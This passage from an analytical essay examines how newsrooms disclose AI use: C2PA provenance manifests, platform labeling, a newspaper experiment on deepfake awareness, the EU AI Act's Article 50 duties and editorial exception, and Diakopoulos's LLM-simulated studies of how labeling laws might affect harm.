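A signed manifest could have helped with the second photograph, but newsrooms have had trouble keeping manifests attached. At one news organization in *Holding the Line*, the software that imported photographs stripped their manifests until the vendor agreed to fix it. The organization can now preserve manifests internally, but its publishing system still doesn't support C2PA, so published photographs lose them.

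Some newsrooms have reasons to avoid the standard. A manifest can reveal where a reporter met an anonymous source, and an authoritarian government could use it to track a photographer. News organizations therefore send some photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't support the standard. These photographers' pictures may then look less trustworthy than a routine photograph from a press conference.

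Platforms have made some progress. A March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled all the test images and videos from OpenAI's models. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* also describes gaps, such as LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failing to recognize images from Meta AI when Instagram recognized some. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), but membership doesn't guarantee that a platform will keep manifests attached. Schellmann and colleagues point out that social media companies already on the committee had chosen not to keep them attached.

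These results only partly support Zier and Diakopoulos's suggestion. Metadata can carry a disclosure to another site if the receiving platform reads it and shows a label, but a newsroom can't make the platform do either.

### Whether fakes send people back to the news

Diakopoulos ended the 2018 essay by predicting that synthetic media could be what "drives the public back into the arms of mainstream news organizations." People who could no longer trust their eyes might instead trust an outlet they knew followed a rigorous process. He repeated the argument in a 2025 interview with iMEdD, a Greek journalism organization. As misinformation grows, he said, people need "reality-based" places where someone has worked slowly and carefully to find out what is true, and he still saw a big opportunity for established brands. He also described the provenance of information as a transparency issue for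 journalism, along with explaining how journalists know what they know and which sources they rely on.

In the same interview he gave a reason to doubt the prediction. People with access to more information have less need to trust any one source, and they may ask a chatbot instead.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports the closest thing to a test, an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. One of the researchers works at the newspaper. Half the readers took a quiz on telling AI-generated images from real ones and got only 28 percent right on average. The others had to say which countries some real pictures came from.

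The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every news source in the survey, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. But among the roughly 6,000 people whose behavior the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz increased their daily visits to the paper's site by 2.5 percent over the next three days compared with the other group. After five months, the share who had canceled their subscriptions was about a third lower, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy paper becomes more valuable when the alternatives get worse faster, even if people trust the paper itself a little less.

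This supports part of the prediction. About 94 percent of the participants already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' visits barely changed. The experiment shows that awareness of fakes can help a respected newspaper keep its audience, but not that it brings back people who have left. The registry entry *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* describes a larger trial in September 2025, but its participants were about 150,000 subscribers of a German outlet, so it can't show whether people who have left come back either.

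The quiz also didn't test the published procedures that Diakopoulos thought would earn people's trust. Some newsrooms explain their checks, as The New York Times did when it described how it assessed a photograph of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs that Donald Trump had posted. But Schellmann and colleagues write that readers still don't see most verification. They also cite surveys showing a broad decline in trust in traditional media, especially among conservatives, as people turn to individual creators. Many of those creators explain their expertise and answer critics in public, so the openness Diakopoulos recommended may lead people to trust them rather than established news brands.

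## The EU AI Act's disclosure duties and his studies of their effect

Almost all the disclosure described so far is voluntary, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made some of it compulsory since August 2, 2026. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Diakopoulos began studying how much such a duty might help, working with Kimon Kieslich and Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam. Julia Barnett of Northwestern joined them later. Their three studies came out before the duty applied, so they deal with the effects people and language models predicted.

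### What Article 50 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, the company that develops an AI system, from the deployer, the organization that uses it. A firm that sells an image generator is a provider, and a newspaper that uses it to illustrate articles is a deployer. The table summarizes the duties for published content, based on the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

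| Content | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output so that machines can detect it | Help with standard editing; output that does not substantially change the user's material |
| Deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | A lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
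| Text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Text under human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility |

Deployers have to make the disclosure clear, and no later than the moment a person first encounters the content.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose systems were on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers of newer systems had to comply at once, and deployers got no extra time. All the duties in the table now apply. Reed Smith, another law firm, adds in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that nobody has to mark output or label deepfakes from before August 2.

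A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) lists what signatories promise. Providers will make their marks as hard to remove as they can and offer a detector whose results ordinary people can understand. Deployers will use icons or labels that people notice under normal conditions. About 190 organizations had signed by July 31, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

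In Diakopoulos's terms, every duty in the table concerns algorithmic presence, or whether AI is used at all. The provider's mark is indirect disclosure and the deployer's notice is direct disclosure. Article 50 does not require a newspaper to disclose other items on his list that are harder for publishers to reveal, such as what data its system used, how the model works or how often the output is wrong.

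The Act also requires little of platforms. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission encourages such companies to preserve marks but does not hold them liable under the Act if they don't. In 2018 Diakopoulos wanted Facebook and YouTube to mark suspect videos themselves. Under the same guidelines, a person who makes a deepfake for purely private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer either.

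Publishers keep some responsibility for a label after the content leaves their site. The Commission expects them to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms with distributors, so that audiences see the label wherever they first encounter the content. This only partly answers Zier and Diakopoulos's question about what happens to a label when a story appears elsewhere, because contracts with distributors don't bind a stranger who copies the article. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

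### The exception for edited text

Under Article 50, a news outlet can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor has reviewed it and someone is responsible for publishing it. This editorial exception is probably the part of Article 50 that matters most to newsrooms, but Zier and Diakopoulos do not mention it in their 2024 paper on labeling.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the Commission wants substantive human review, not a cursory check, and that the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after the editor signs off. Munch notes that media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The invented newspaper from earlier, whose duty editor checks each AI-written summary, could therefore probably drop its "AI-generated" label if it were in the EU. It would need the label again if software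 shortened the summary after the check. The exception does not cover deepfakes, so a newsroom must disclose them even if its editors have approved them.

For most newsroom text, following Zier and Diakopoulos's advice to show what the human editors did is voluntary. Article 50 exempts publishers from disclosing AI use in text that an editor has reviewed, and they don't have to tell readers that the review took place. Labels often lowered trust in experiments, so many publishers will be tempted to use the exception.

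If they do, the label will appear mostly on text that nobody checked, and it will become closer to a warning about quality than to a neutral description of how the text was produced. Readers will learn very little from a missing label, because the article could be the work of a reporter or of a language model with an editor. The exception therefore makes Zier and Diakopoulos's worry about unlabeled articles more serious.

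There is still a good case for the exception. A careful editor protects readers from a wrong tax figure better than a label can, and it gives publishers a reason to employ one. The exception also requires someone to take responsibility for the text, which Diakopoulos had asked for since 2015. But readers can't see whether the review was careful.

### What people expected from the draft law

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people living in EU countries to write a story of about 300 words showing how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. They removed stories that were off topic or that looked rushed or AI-written, which left 119. The writers were 35 news consumers, 41 content creators, such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 technology developers.

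The participants then read a short description of the disclosure duty (Article 52 in the draft) and said whether it would change their story. In all three groups, the most common answer was that it would be highly effective, with 43 people saying so in total. Another 23 thought it would work in part, typically because they saw it as a step in the right direction that would not solve every harm, and 23 expected no effect. The rest were unsure, expected only a small effect, thought the same outcome would happen another way, or found the duty irrelevant to their story.

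Some of the doubters compared labels to the warnings on cigarette packs, which people stop noticing. Others thought the authorities could not enforce the duty, or that malicious actors would ignore it. Content creators were the most skeptical, with 29 percent (11 people) expecting no effect, compared with 15 percent of news consumers (five people), though both groups were small.

The optimists mostly thought that disclosure would stop fake news because readers would know that AI had made it. They were confusing process labels, which disclose how content was made, with labels that flag misleading content. Zier and Diakopoulos suspected the same confusion among survey respondents. As the doubters pointed out, malicious actors also have no reason to label their fakes.

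The question also described a broader duty than the one now in force. Participants read that anyone using generative AI to create content must clearly disclose it, with no exception for edited text, so some of their optimism was about a requirement that the EU did not adopt.

### Mary and the other stories

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) took 50 types of harm from the 2023 study and had GPT-4 write three stories for each, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50 and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force, pairing each original with its rewrite. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm and dropped 11 types where too few did, including discrimination, which left 117 pairs.

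They recruited 234 people in the United States. Each person read three pairs, and six people rated every pair. Half saw the original first, and the other half saw the rewritten version first. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the harm an average severity of 3.66 in the originals and 0.38 lower in the versions with the law. Their average rating of how many people the harm would affect also fell, by 0.23 from 3.79. The results varied considerably by theme.

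| Theme | Change in average severity |
|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | −0.72 |
| Labor | −0.63 |
| Political harms | −0.56 |
| Well-being | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness of the media | −0.36 |
| Media quality | −0.34 |
| Education, security, social cohesion | No significant change |

One of the autonomy stories is about Mary, a reader stuck in an echo chamber of highly partisan political news. The raters gave it an average severity of 4.67. In the rewritten version, every AI-generated article carries the label "AI-generated". Mary begins to question what she reads, looks for articles by human authors with opposing arguments, and ends up in charge of her own opinions. The average severity falls to 2.67.

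Labels help Mary only if three things happen. Publishers have to label AI articles, which Article 50 does not require if editors have reviewed them. The label has to make her doubt what she reads, but Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. She also has to know which articles humans wrote, which she couldn't do if edited AI articles looked the same. GPT-4 generated all of these steps, and the raters judged how bad the resulting story was, not whether a label would really affect a reader this way.

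The table suggests that GPT-4 may have overstated the law's effect. Severity fell most for copyright, in stories about AI news generators that stole or leaked protected work, which Article 50 doesn't prevent. Article 50 also doesn't stop a newspaper from replacing its reporters, yet severity fell nearly twice as much for labor as for media quality, where one would expect a label to help more directly. Perhaps readers in those stories avoided labeled articles and so kept journalists in work, or perhaps the model wrote a milder story whenever its prompt described a new law. The study didn't include a third version rewritten under an irrelevant law, which would have helped separate these explanations. The model did not soften all themes equally, since three showed no significant change.

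The severity of one harm, media fatigue, rose slightly with the law (by 0.22, not a significant change). Barnett and colleagues suggest that labels give tired readers one more thing to process.

The raters also disagreed with one another. A later paper, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), reports that their average agreement was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. Averages over hundreds of ratings can still be informative, but the score for a single story, such as Mary's, depends heavily on which six people read it. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had proposed the method only as a first step that needs few resources, to help policymakers choose what to test properly.

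### Labels compared with other policies

The 2026 study, which Helberger and Diakopoulos also worked on, compared 62 measures that members of the public had suggested against three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The measures ranged from digital literacy lessons in schools to a complete ban on AI. Barnett and colleagues gave each combination of measures a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

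The weights α, β and γ let a policymaker decide how much each part counts. To estimate harm reduction, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrite three stories as if the measures were law and then rate both versions. They had adjusted its instructions until its ratings resembled people's. Political manipulation alone had 31 possible measures and so more than 2 billion combinations, too many to test. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which started with random combinations, joined parts of the better ones, made small random changes and repeated this until it stopped finding improvements.

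The public support score is the average priority people gave a measure (up to 3) multiplied by their average agreement with it (up to 7). Transparency by news publishers about any use of AI got 2.80 for priority and 6.75 for agreement, for a score of 18.90 out of 21. The cost scale runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Measure | Public support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tech companies are transparent about data collection and use | 19.74 | 2 |
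| News publishers are transparent about any use of AI in stories | 18.90 | 1 |
| News publishers label content made with AI assistance | 18.68 | 1 |
| Social media companies label AI-generated posts | 18.16 | Nonviable |
| Government requires labels on any use of AI in journalism | 16.03 | Nonviable |

A shorter table in the paper lists publisher transparency's score as 19.74, but this appears to be an error. The full list gives that score to the tech companies' measure, and the text ranks publisher transparency second.

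The algorithm included publisher transparency in 50 percent of its final policies against political manipulation and 56 percent of those against sensationalism. Those shares are high, but some other measures appeared more often. Data transparency by tech companies was in 69 percent of the policies against manipulation, and publisher fact-checking combined with rejecting sensationalized stories was in 63 percent of those against sensationalism. The algorithm also gave measures points for being cheap and popular, whether or not they reduced harm. When the researchers set the weight for harm reduction to zero, it picked one cheap, popular measure for each harm.

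The estimates of harm reduction are weak evidence about labels in particular. In one rewritten story, eight measures are in force, including publisher transparency. An article flagged as involving AI still has a headline claiming that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight, and a laborer named John is still drawn to such headlines. This story is much gloomier than Mary's, but it is no better as evidence. The researchers had instructed the rating model to treat "subtle or ignored disclosures" as weak protection, so a low score for a label could partly reflect that instruction.

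The nonviable ratings also need careful reading, because the cost panel consisted of the four researchers, Diakopoulos among them, and a single vote was enough to rule a measure out. Barnett and colleagues rejected labels on social media posts because nobody can reliably identify all AI-generated content. That is a sound objection to a duty to label every AI post, but a platform could still label the posts that carry a provider's mark, and some already do. Article 50 avoids part of the problem by giving the duties to the companies that make or use the AI system and so know where the content came from.

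At least one member of the panel also thought the government could not require labels on all AI use in journalism. The paper doesn't explain this vote, though it defines nonviable measures as legally or technically infeasible and mentions freedom of the press as a reason for rejecting penalties for fake news. When o3-mini rewrote the stories, its instructions presented every chosen measure as legislation, including transparency by news publishers. The simulation therefore allowed a legal duty on publishers to disclose AI use, even though the panel had excluded a government requirement to label it.

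Raters strongly agreed that publishers should label content made with AI assistance (6.67 out of 7), although they were recruited online and were not a representative sample. Article 50 requires less disclosure than they supported, because it exempts edited text.
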